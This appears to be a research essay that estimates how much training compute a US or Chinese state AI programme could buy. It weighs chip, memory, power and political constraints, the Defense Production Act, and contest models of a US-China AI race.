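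| Budget | Late-2026 level | What $244 billion a year would pay for | Multiple | Cost of a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies' yearly capital spending on AI infrastructure | About $800 billion | $1,044 billion, including the companies' own spending | 1.3 | $8 trillion a year, about 24% of GDP |
| One developer's yearly computing bill | About $40 billion | $244 billion | 6 | $400 billion a year, about 1.2% of GDP |
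| One final training run | $0.5–1 billion | About $50 billion | 50–100 | $5–10 billion, at most 0.03% of GDP |

The last row needs some explanation, because the $732 billion buys machines that outlast the run. If they last four years, 100 days of their life costs:

$$732 \text{ billion dollars} \times \frac{100}{1461} \approx 50 \text{ billion dollars}$$

Comparing $732 billion with a $0.5 billion run would overstate the project's increase in spending by a factor of about 15, putting it at more than a thousandfold.

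A second method gives a similar answer. Amazon's Indiana site cost $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $732 billion would buy about 15 million H100-equivalents. Renting that many for 100 days at $2 an hour each would cost $70 billion. In that time, at 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision, they would do about 4.4e28 FLOP, almost 90 times as much as the training run for Grok 4. With 8-bit precision, they would do about 175 times as much as that run. Chips will improve over the three years, so the real figure would be somewhat higher.

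Even the lower end of the baseline may be more than a typical frontier model costs to train. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, 1e26 FLOP costs about $160 million. A $50 billion run would cost more than 300 times as much. A few Claude models may have taken more compute, and other developers may train differently. Still, a medium-sized government agency could afford the training runs that now produce some of the best models in the world.

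### Pooling the machines that companies already use

OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If it used all of that compute on one training run for 100 days, it could already make a run costing about $14 billion, 14 to 27 times as much as a $0.5–1 billion run. The five best-resourced developers together had at most three to five times OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Pooling all of it for 100 days would allow a run costing roughly $40 billion to $70 billion, about what three years of Apollo-scale spending would pay for.

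The government could do this without buying any chips, but it would probably owe the companies compensation for lost revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $105 billion a year by August. If they stopped serving customers for 100 days, they would lose about $29 billion in revenue, and many customers might never come back.

A milder version would take no computing away from customers. OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing for final training runs in 2024. If five developers pooled their research computing and used half of it to train a single model, that run could be 15 to 25 times as large as one developer's usual final runs for a year combined. The computing left for other research would fall from 90% to 50% of the pool, a cut of about 44%.

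The cut would fall on experiments, synthetic data and models that companies never release. Companies that keep their results secret duplicate much of this work, so a merged project could drop some of it without losing anything. But the experiments also produce better algorithms, and rival teams often try different things. The amount of duplication is hard to estimate because companies don't publish their failures.

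A rough calculation suggests that a project could tolerate losing the experiments for a short time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 100 days of progress improves efficiency by a factor of only about 1.35. A project could lose all of that progress and still gain far more from a training run 50 times larger.

One reason developers don't already concentrate their computing in a single training run is that a model that takes far more computing to train is often more expensive to run, and companies have to serve it to millions of people at a price they will pay. An intelligence agency looking for software flaws would care much less about the running cost. Another reason is that the larger training run might fail. Epoch AI points out that scaling up by that much requires a series of trial runs, each of which takes time, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far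 more staff effort than the company had expected.

OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, because it had found better ways to improve the model. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT releases, its pretraining would have taken about 1e27 FLOP, according to Transformer. At the prices used above, that would have cost $1.6 billion, which OpenAI could easily have paid.

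A project can also pool existing machines only once. After it has taken over the leading developers' machines, its computing power can grow no faster than the supply of new chips unless it takes capacity from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute for frontier models has been growing fivefold a year. A national project's training compute would therefore make one large jump and then probably grow more slowly than the industry's did before it.

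### China

Public money could raise total AI spending proportionally more in China than in the United States, because Chinese companies spend less. If they invest $140 billion in 2026 and the state contributes about $56 billion, the total is roughly $200 billion. China's GDP is about $20 trillion, so spending another 0.8% of it would add $160 billion a year. That would multiply national capital spending by 1.8, compared with 1.3 in the United States. The companies' figure includes some spending unrelated to AI, so the true multiple could well be higher.

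Denain and Wu's estimates for one year imply that MiniMax and Z.ai each spent around $30 million on final training runs. A national project spending $160 billion a year for three years would buy $480 billion of infrastructure, and using it for 100 days would cost $33 billion, about a thousand times what each company spent. Both companies are small. Alibaba and ByteDance almost certainly spend more on training, but they don't disclose how much.

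China would find it hard to spend the money. At $50,000 each, $480 billion would buy more than nine million H100-equivalents, but export controls and the memory shortage keep China from getting nearly that many quickly. Pooling the country's chips may be the better option here too. China could use an estimated 4.6 million H100-equivalents from all sources in 2026. If a project could put all of them on a single run for 100 days, at 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the run would use about 1.4e28 FLOP, 27 times as much as Grok 4's training.

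No project could do that in practice, because about a million of those H100-equivalents are rented abroad, others are smuggled, and many sit in half-empty data centres in different provinces. But a tenth of the total in one place would be enough for a run almost three times the size of Grok 4's. China would also give up less by pooling its domestic machines than the United States would, since many Chinese data centres have spare capacity.

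The Chinese government has more direct influence over its companies than the US government, so it should find it easier to order them to pool their resources. It would still have to persuade fierce competitors to share their methods and staff, and it has so far shown no sign of trying.

### How much time a larger budget saves

AI budgets are growing so fast that the private sector may reach a given multiple soon without help. The time it would take is:

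$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln(\text{multiple})}{\ln(\text{growth per year})}$$

The table applies this to the multiples that $244 billion a year would give in the United States. It uses 70% annual growth for capital spending, the hyperscalers' trend since 2023.

| Budget | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold rise | Project's multiple | Time for companies to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital spending | 1.7-fold | 4.3 years | 1.3 | 6 months |
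| One developer's yearly computing bill | 3- to 4-fold | 1.7–2.1 years | 6 | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Cost of one final run | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years | 50–100 | 3.1–3.7 years |

Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the cost rises tenfold in about 2.2 years. Training compute, measured in FLOP, rises tenfold in 17 months if it grows fivefold a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses that growth in training compute will slow to 3.5-fold a year, in which case a tenfold rise would take 22 months.

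Purchases alone would give a state-funded project a net gain of between one and eight months. The last row of the table shows a lead of more than three years, but the project needs three years to buy its machines, and by then companies could have almost caught up with it.

Epoch AI's project would also save less time than a 500-fold increase suggests. Grok 3 came out in February 2025. If training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they would reach 500 times the size of Grok 3's in 3.9 to 4.5 years, between the end of 2028 and August 2029. A project that finished at the end of 2027 would be one to one and a half years ahead of that trend, a little less than the two years Epoch gives.

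Private data centres may catch up even sooner. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would grow from the 1.5 million H100-equivalents at SpaceX's site to 17 million, the size of the project in Epoch's first estimate, in about two years, at the end of 2028. A three-year national programme that began in January 2027 would finish a year later. The trend may not last that long, because at today's prices a 17-million site would cost about as much as American companies are investing in AI infrastructure in all of 2026. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated a slower trend and did not expect a system of roughly this speed until June 2030.

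Pooling saves more time than buying because the machines already exist. If a government could take them over within a few months, it might carry out a training run in 2027 of a size that the cost trend would not reach until about 2030. It would then lose part of this lead each year as chip supply limited its growth.

### What extra computing buys when algorithms improve quickly

Extra computing brings AI progress forward by less time than it brings computing forward, because models also improve through better algorithms and data. Researchers combine the two sources of progress in "effective compute", which multiplies a run's FLOP by the efficiency of its algorithms. If FLOP grow fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. A tenfold increase in FLOP alone is then worth about 17 months of growth in FLOP, but only about 10 months of growth in effective compute.

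A tenfold increase in computing may bring forward even less. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60–80% of overall progress. That leaves at most 20–40% for additional computing, so the increase would be worth three to seven months.

The practical effect of those months is less certain. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model by about one standard deviation of human ability, enough to move a test-taker from the middle of the field to the top sixth. A hundredfold increase would add two standard deviations, moving the same test-taker to about the top 2%. The estimate is based partly on how much better GPT-4 did than GPT-3.5 on exams for people, and its margin of error is large.

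The same conversion gives a more hopeful result for China. Dario Amodei thinks American models are usually no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026). At 15-fold annual growth, that lead is a factor of 4 to 15 in effective compute. A pooled Chinese run could in theory close that gap if Chinese developers' algorithms were as good as American ones and American developers did not make a similar jump in the meantime.

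The best recent evidence on how fast models are improving is the record of pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November 2026. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

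According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and GPT-4.5, which took a much larger training run, reached 0.876. A fall of 0.034 takes a year and a half at the old rate but less than three months at the new one. A government that paid for a similar jump in size now might gain only as much as OpenAI would achieve by itself in the time needed to sign the contract.

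That comparison would be unfair if larger runs caused the new rate, and they may have, in part. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and used up a backlog of research ideas and spare computing in a few months. If so, extra computing helped a great deal in 2026, but the fast rate will end once the backlog is gone. The data may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI measured loss on a fairly small sample of its own code, and the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

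Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that much of Claude's recent improvement came from better algorithms and that outsiders overestimate the computing used to train it, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs grow little. Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing efficient, but it says that the disclosure helps its competitors.

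Loss leaves out much of what makes current models useful. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, it measures only the first stage of training and ignores reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. ITHome reported the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
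|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The larger pretraining run behind GPT-4.5 added 10 points to GPT-4o's score, while reinforcement learning added 22 points to a model with almost the same loss. A project that put its whole budget into pretraining one huge model could therefore fall behind a company that spent far less but trained its model better afterwards. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of computing, so the lesson for a state is mostly about how to divide its computing between the two.

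Better data might also let a project get more from the same budget. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it 44 times as efficient, a gain of about 1.9 times a year. This is lower than the threefold annual rate used above, probably in part because their largest runs used only 1e19 FLOP, tens of millions of times less than a frontier run.

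Small experiments can miss gains that appear only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 1e20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 1e25. If many methods behave like this, the effects of computing and algorithms can't be separated as neatly as the calculations above assume, and a run 100 times larger than any before it might produce a better model than the trends predict. Its designers would also be relying on methods that nobody had tested near that size.

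## What besides money would limit a state programme?

Shortages of chips, memory and electricity would probably limit a state programme before money did, at least for the first two or three years. The estimate that $244 billion a year could fund a training run 50 to 100 times as expensive as the largest known one assumes the government can buy as many machines as it likes at today's prices. In late 2026 it couldn't, because memory makers had already promised nearly all of their 2027 output to other customers. A large new buyer would have to pay more, wait, or take chips from companies that were going to use them.

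### Chips and memory

An AI chip depends on three scarce things: advanced logic, which does the arithmetic; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data; and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A government could get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. Getting more packaging or HBM would require new production lines, because AI chips already use nearly all of both.

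Memory may be the tightest of the three limits. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Customers have reserved almost all AI memory for 2027 and 2028, according to Moody's (reported by Key4biz). it-daily's *Memory Supply Tightens*, which relies on unnamed industry sources, reports that the three companies have also allocated their ordinary memory for 2027. A manufacturer that switched ordinary lines to HBM would therefore have to take memory already allocated to other customers. Samsung said in April that its supply would fall further short of demand in 2027 than in 2026, Seok reported in Digital Today.

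TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, is expanding quickly but can't keep up with demand. In June its chief executive, C. C. Wei, called this year's growth in demand "insane" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October Wei told investors that packaging capacity was still short even though TSMC adds a lot of it every year, NOWnews reported. TSMC's next 3-nanometre factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, will start production between early 2027 and 2028. Money that Congress appropriated in 2027 would come too late to change most of those dates.

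### Is 7.4 gigawatts enough?

One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build, so $244 billion would buy:

$$\frac{244}{38} \approx 6.4 \text{ gigawatts}$$

An earlier Epoch AI estimate of $44 billion in capital spending per gigawatt gives 5.5 gigawatts a year, so about 6 is a fair figure. Cooling and other equipment add around 14% to the electricity a site needs. Six gigawatts a year is modest beside what companies are already building. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add more than 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, about eight times as much.

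In its article on an AI Manhattan Project, Epoch AI made the power problem look much easier than it is. It calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents, all the AI chips it expected in the United States by the end of 2027, would need only 7.4 gigawatts. The calculation has four steps:

1. A server with eight H100s needs 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. At that rate, 27 million chips need 34 gigawatts.
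2. Cooling and other overheads add 10%, bringing the total to 38 gigawatts.
3. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, which roughly halves the total to 18.5 gigawatts.
4. The chips run at 40% utilisation, so multiplying by 0.4 gives 7.4 gigawatts.

The fourth step is almost certainly a mistake. A chip at 40% utilisation uses far more than 40% of its maximum power, because it and the memory and network around it keep drawing electricity while it waits for data. In its later model of data-centre costs, Epoch AI assumed that sites use 71% of their capacity on average, but applied this figure only to the electricity bill. The grid connection still has to be large enough for peak demand.

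Two other figures support the estimate of 18.5 gigawatts. According to Pilz and colleagues, xAI's Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1,500 watts per chip, which is slightly more than the 1,400 watts that the first two steps give. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a forecast of 20 to 30 gigawatts for all American AI data centres by late 2027.

The correction matters most if the project puts all its chips in one place. The Manhattan Project article suggested powering such a site with the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, but 18.5 gigawatts is more than twice that, and over three times New York City's average use. At the article's prices, 18.5 gigawatts of generating capacity would cost about $20 billion, under 3% of the three-year budget of $732 billion. Building it in time would be harder, because power plants of over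 3 gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build. A project that pooled existing chips could leave them where they already have electricity and train across several sites, if it could connect the sites well enough.

New sites also have to wait for a grid connection, which can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, according to Key4biz. Moody's warns lenders in *Power without delivery* that a finished data centre may earn nothing until its electricity arrives. Even a connected site can lose grid power. In October 2026 an emergency order allowed an electricity distributor to move large customers to back-up power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Back-up generators mostly burn diesel, and a gigawatt-scale site running on them could reach the pollution threshold for a major federal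 permit within hours. Frequent interruptions could also delay a long training run.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that people exaggerate these problems. They counted more than 24 gigawatts in advanced construction on just 40 campuses, all due in 2027. But they think the supply of memory and logic chips could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. If so, faster construction might only leave finished buildings empty until chips arrive.

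### Why ten times the money buys far less than ten times the computing

When supply is tight, extra spending partly raises prices. Economists describe how strongly supply responds with an elasticity, *e*: if the price rises by 1%, suppliers produce *e*% more. Spending is price times quantity, so it grows in proportion to price to the power 1 + *e*. If total spending rises *k*-fold, then:

$$\text{price rises by } k^{1/(1+e)}, \qquad \text{computing rises by } k^{e/(1+e)}$$

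At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the money raises prices 4.6-fold and buys only about 2.2 times the computing.

| Elasticity | Computing from 10 times the money | Computing from 100 times the money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 3 | 5.6 times | 32 times |

These multiples apply to everyone's combined spending, so they matter for national or worldwide capital spending but hardly at all for a single training run. Raising the cost of one run tenfold would take $5 billion to $10 billion. That is less than 1% of the $1.56 trillion that Gartner expects the world to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, so it would barely move prices.

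A programme costing $244 billion a year lies in between and would raise worldwide spending by about 16%. At an elasticity of 0.5, prices would rise by 10% and total computing by only 5%. The government would still get its machines, but about two-thirds of them would otherwise have gone to other buyers. At an elasticity of *e*, the share taken from others is roughly 1/(1 + *e*). This crowding out hurts the country more than the project, which could have a much larger training run while American companies had less computing for everything else.

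Nobody has a reliable estimate of the elasticity, and 0.5 is only an assumption. The elasticity should be low over a few months, because factories running at full capacity can't produce much more at any price. It should be much higher over several years, since manufacturers can build new factories and train workers, and prices may then fall again.

TSMC's prices and expansion plans show both effects. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible increase of up to 20% in packaging prices. TSMC is also reportedly considering charging 5% to 10% more for its most advanced wafers in 2027, and premiums for capacity beyond a customer's allotment could raise some costs by as much as 25%. Industry estimates in the same article put TSMC's capacity at about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 227,000 in 2027. Supply is less elastic than this growth suggests,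 because TSMC planned much of the expansion around orders it already had. A government that placed its first order now would find the new capacity largely taken, and toolmakers now take up to eight months to deliver the equipment for more.

### Delays that build on one another

Bigger projects also take longer to start. Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait between planning an investment in computing and using it. The estimates measure a project's size by the total value of one developer's computing, not the cost of a training run.

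| Total investment | What the developer has to do | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Get a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Get a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

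Between the first and last rows, investment rises ten-thousandfold, or four tenfold steps, and the delay grows by four to five years. This suggests that each tenfold increase adds about a year. On this basis, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. The estimate is rough, and according to the article, the true figure might be only four months per tenfold increase.

The table is now too pessimistic a guide to a $732 billion project. Such a project is above the table's last row, so it would seem to need new factories that couldn't open within three years. But the table dates from when the whole industry was smaller, and American companies now invest more than $800 billion in a single year. The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared yet either. The prediction was based on OpenAI's computing growing 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI expects to spend three times as much on computing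 in 2026 as in 2025. Builders have also become faster. xAI finished its first Colossus site in 122 days, and Quartz (2026) reported that five gigawatt-scale data centres were due to open this year.

But a government would find it hard to avoid the long queue by renting cloud capacity. Amazon's chief executive has said that its cloud capacity for 2027 is largely sold out and that customers have already bought a good part of 2028, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*. His statement excludes one of Amazon's main server-rental services.

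Trial runs could also cause delay. Methods that work at one scale can fail at another, so researchers planning a run 100 times larger than any before it would probably want to try one about ten times larger first. If the trial took 100 days and they needed another two or three months to understand the results, this would add about half a year. That would directly delay the final run of a project that pools existing machines, while a project that buys new ones can do its trials as it waits for delivery.

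### Politics, staff and security

The US government has trouble committing money several years ahead. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that by late October the House had passed three of the 12 spending bills for fiscal 2027, and the full Senate had passed none. Temporary funding ends on 11 December, and Congress may extend it into early 2027. Agencies normally can't start new programmes under such extensions. Congress can provide money for several years at once, as it sometimes does for weapons, but a three-year AI project funded yearly would need Congress to approve funding three times.

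Other defence needs compete for the money. The war against Iran used up many American missiles, and Senator John Cornyn said the Pentagon was short of funds to replace them, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

Federal debt is a weaker limit at this scale. The government already borrows close to $2 trillion a year, so another $244 billion would increase its borrowing by roughly an eighth. At 4% interest, the full $732 billion would cost about $29 billion a year to finance. Borrowing this much would be unpopular but possible. But a tenfold rise in national capital spending, to $8 trillion a year, would force the government to borrow several times what it does now or raise taxes to wartime levels.

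Many voters don't want data centres near them. DCD reported that communities across the United States approved local bans and restrictions in the November elections. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue that such bans have less effect than people think. Even so, a government that wanted one enormous campus would have fewer places to put it than a company building several smaller ones.

Skilled staff are harder to find than land. Lockwood, who left a national laboratory's computing centre and later joined Microsoft, advises public institutions to plan for staff constantly leaving for industry. Lockwood also notes that a 50-megawatt site sounds big to the government. A budget of $244 billion would buy the equivalent of more than 120 such sites every year. The Pentagon could hire companies to build and run the machines, which is how it buys most complex equipment, but those companies would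 need to take the staff off their own projects.

Security rules would slow the work further. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, who normally can't get a US security clearance. Dividing a secret project into small compartments also stops people from learning from one another's failures. Vetting everyone on a building site would be difficult too, since OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. Satellites can see the cooling equipment of any large data centre, so it would be easier to keep a project's methods secret than its existence.

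Security rules could also slow construction. According to National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026), an August 2026 order lets the Energy Department ban or restrict foreign-made grid equipment that it considers a security risk. The department has not yet decided what the order covers. A broad ban could protect data centres from sabotage but make them wait longer for transformers.

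### What a state can do that companies can't

The government's strongest advantage is the Defense Production Act, which lets it require companies to fill its orders first. It could, for example, order Nvidia to deliver chips to a national project before its commercial customers. The government used the Act more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the Manhattan Project had a similar power through its top "AAA" priority rating.

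Such orders help the project but add no supply, so they also crowd out other buyers. In late 2020 priority orders for Covid-19 vaccines took over production slots at the manufacturer Catalent, and Horizon Therapeutics ran short of an unrelated drug for a serious eye disease. The Act also has no direct force in Taiwan or South Korea. Washington could give orders to Micron, but it would have to persuade TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix.

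A second part of the Act lets the government pay for new capacity through loans, guarantees, purchase commitments and shared costs. In April 2026 Trump authorised the Energy Department to use these tools for power plants, fuel supplies and grid equipment, and waived requirements such as notifying Congress and waiting before acting, according to Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*.

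Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the department had a fund of $1 billion, less than half a percent of $244 billion. In October the department promised up to $50 million towards a two-year project that should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. That is up to about $170 million of public money per gigawatt, compared with $38 billion for a gigawatt-scale data centre. If a lack of transmission lines is holding up a site, paying for them could be one of the cheapest ways to get more computing.

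But other money went to coal plants and a long-delayed gas pipeline, and officials announced several projects alongside Republicans in close election races. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries by defining national defence ever more broadly. An AI programme with much more money would attract even more lobbying.

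Using the Act can also be slow. A national AI project might need companies to pool computing under one of the Act's voluntary agreements. Trump authorised such an agreement for weapons makers in June 2026, about nine months after the Pentagon official responsible began working on it, even though the country was running short of missiles for part of that time.

Federal land and faster permits can shorten some delays without much spending. In July 2025 the Energy Department offered four sites for private data centres and power plants, in addition to the land on military bases. Faster permits can save more time. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. A Senate bill announced in September 2026 would limit the most detailed reviews to two years and give opponents 150 days to sue. If it passes, it could help most with transmission lines and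 power plants, but it would not increase the supply of memory.

Purchase guarantees could do more to expand chip production, because manufacturers most fear building factories that nobody needs. TSMC has sent staff to the United States to check that its customers' customers are building data centres and finding power for them. If a government promised to buy chips for ten years whatever happened to the AI market, manufacturers could expand with less risk. This would raise the elasticity in the formula.

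Government purchase guarantees for chips have a good precedent. In 1962 the US government bought the entire American output of integrated circuits, mainly for missiles and Apollo. By 1968 the average price had fallen from about $50 to just over $2, and private customers bought most of the output. Guarantees would matter less for AI chips, which already have a huge private market, and they wouldn't increase supply before about 2029. A government that expects to want a very large training run in the 2030s should therefore order factories well before it orders the run.

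### A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would make Congress much more willing to spend on AI but cut off most of the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI notes that TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the 3- and 5-nanometre chips used in AI. The company is planning 13 new factories in Taiwan and only five or six abroad. Its Arizona factories make advanced logic chips, but in October it was still considering whether to do advanced packaging in the United States. Without packaging, many of those chips would be useless for training.

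The crowding-out formula can include such a loss. If the war leaves a fraction *a* of normal supply at any given price, computing changes by:

$$a^{1/(1+e)} \times k^{e/(1+e)}$$

If 80% of supply disappeared and governments and companies together spent ten times as much, they would get 74% as much new computing as before, assuming a price elasticity of supply of 0.5. In the first months, when the elasticity might be nearer 0.2, they would get less than 40% as much.

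The machines already in data centres would still work, and the United States has far more of them than China. Pooling those machines would be the only fast way to carry out a much larger training run, and a president could justify doing so more easily in wartime. The armed forces would also need missiles, ships and electronics, some of which depend on the same factories and priority orders. The war might therefore lead to one exceptionally large run on existing machines, followed by several years in which nobody could repeat it because new chips were too scarce.

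## Does great-power rivalry push AI budgets up, and is racing a sound reason to spend?

Rivalry gives a state a reason to spend more on AI when its rival does, but how much more depends on what each believes about the other. American leaders often say the United States is in a race with China that it must win. So far this belief has led more to lighter regulation and tighter chip controls than to public money for training. Several researchers argue that racing harder would make the United States less safe.

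### How one state's spending affects another's

Economists model this kind of rivalry as a contest. Two states compete for a prize, such as the military advantage of having the best AI, and each values winning at *V* dollars. Each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. A state that spends *x* while its rival spends *y* can then expect a net gain of:

$$V \times \frac{x}{x+y} - x$$

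Each extra dollar raises the chance of winning by less than the one before. The state should stop when another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens at:

$$x = \sqrt{Vy} - y$$

If both states follow this rule, each spends *V*/4 and has an even chance of winning, and together they spend half the value of the prize. Their chances would be the same if each spent a tenth as much, so both would gain from an agreement to spend less, provided neither cheated.

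The race is smaller if the rival cares less about winning:

| Value of winning to the rival | Leader spends | Rival spends | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V* | 0.25*V* | 0.25*V* | 50% |
| *V*/2 | 0.22*V* | 0.11*V* | 67% |
| *V*/4 | 0.16*V* | 0.04*V* | 80% |
| *V*/10 | 0.08*V* | 0.01*V* | 91% |

Suppose the rival values winning at *V*/4, but the leader thinks the rival values it at *V*, as the leader does. The leader then spends 0.25*V*, which is 56% more than it would if it knew the rival's true valuation. If the rival doesn't notice, the extra money raises the leader's chance of winning by only six percentage points. But a rival that sees the higher spending does best to drop out, so a state can sometimes gain by spending heavily where its rival can see it.

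The formula also implies that a state should never spend more than *V*/4, however much its rival spends. If the rival goes above that amount, the state does best to reduce its own budget. The limit is higher if small leads matter more. If the chances of winning depend on the squares of the two budgets, for example, each state spends *V*/2, and together they spend the full value of the prize. People who believe that a short lead in AI would be decisive are assuming something like this.

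In the model it doesn't matter who pays, so private investment can make public money unnecessary. National capital spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 is about $800 billion in the United States, from companies, and about $200 billion in China, from companies and the state combined. The United States should go beyond $800 billion against China's $200 billion only if winning is worth more than $5 trillion a year, about 15% of US GDP. Adding $244 billion a year, as in Epoch AI's imagined national project, would make sense only if winning were worth about $7.7 trillion a year. This is a crude test, because most AI infrastructure serves ordinary customers, and a government could spend its own money on something more useful in a conflict.

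The model predicts the four-to-one ratio if China values winning a quarter as much as the United States does. But China might value winning just as much and be unable to buy the chips. If China cares less, an extra $244 billion a year of American spending should lead it to cut its own spending by about half. If it lacks chips, it already wants to spend far more than $200 billion, and the extra American spending would not discourage it.

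### Is China racing towards AGI?

China's government certainly wants to lead in AI. It is much less clear whether China is rushing to build AGI before the United States, because neither its "AI Plus" guidelines nor its current five-year plan specifies an amount for frontier training.

Governments put little money directly into training runs, which also suggests that they don't expect a decisive breakthrough within two or three years. A government that did would probably behave differently, for example by pooling the country's best chips for one large run.

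Purchases of foreign chips are another clue to whether China is racing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s because they were trying to build up their own chip industry, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A country racing to get ahead soon would want every good chip it could get, while one preparing for decades of competition might accept slower progress to avoid depending on its rival. Bessent has an interest in presenting the low orders as China's choice, since American licensing rules also discourage them.

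Chinese developers talk about AGI much as American ones do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal and that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem than a lack of money. In September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu called AGI only a starting point toward superintelligence. These statements are good evidence of what the companies want, though they also help attract staff and investors. They are weak evidence of what the government would pay for.

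Analysts disagree about how far China is pursuing AGI. Johnson, at the Jamestown Foundation, thinks Chinese leaders see AGI as something the country must own. William Hannas and colleagues at CSET argued in 2025 that Wuhan is pursuing another route to AGI, through systems that learn from the physical world, which outsiders could miss if they watched only large language models. That route might not need enormous training runs. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese state race to superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could help cause one.

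In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Commission member Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the commission's report offered hardly any evidence of this. Much of the evidence it did offer showed that China wanted to lead in AI generally, which justifies competition but not necessarily a crash programme with one goal.

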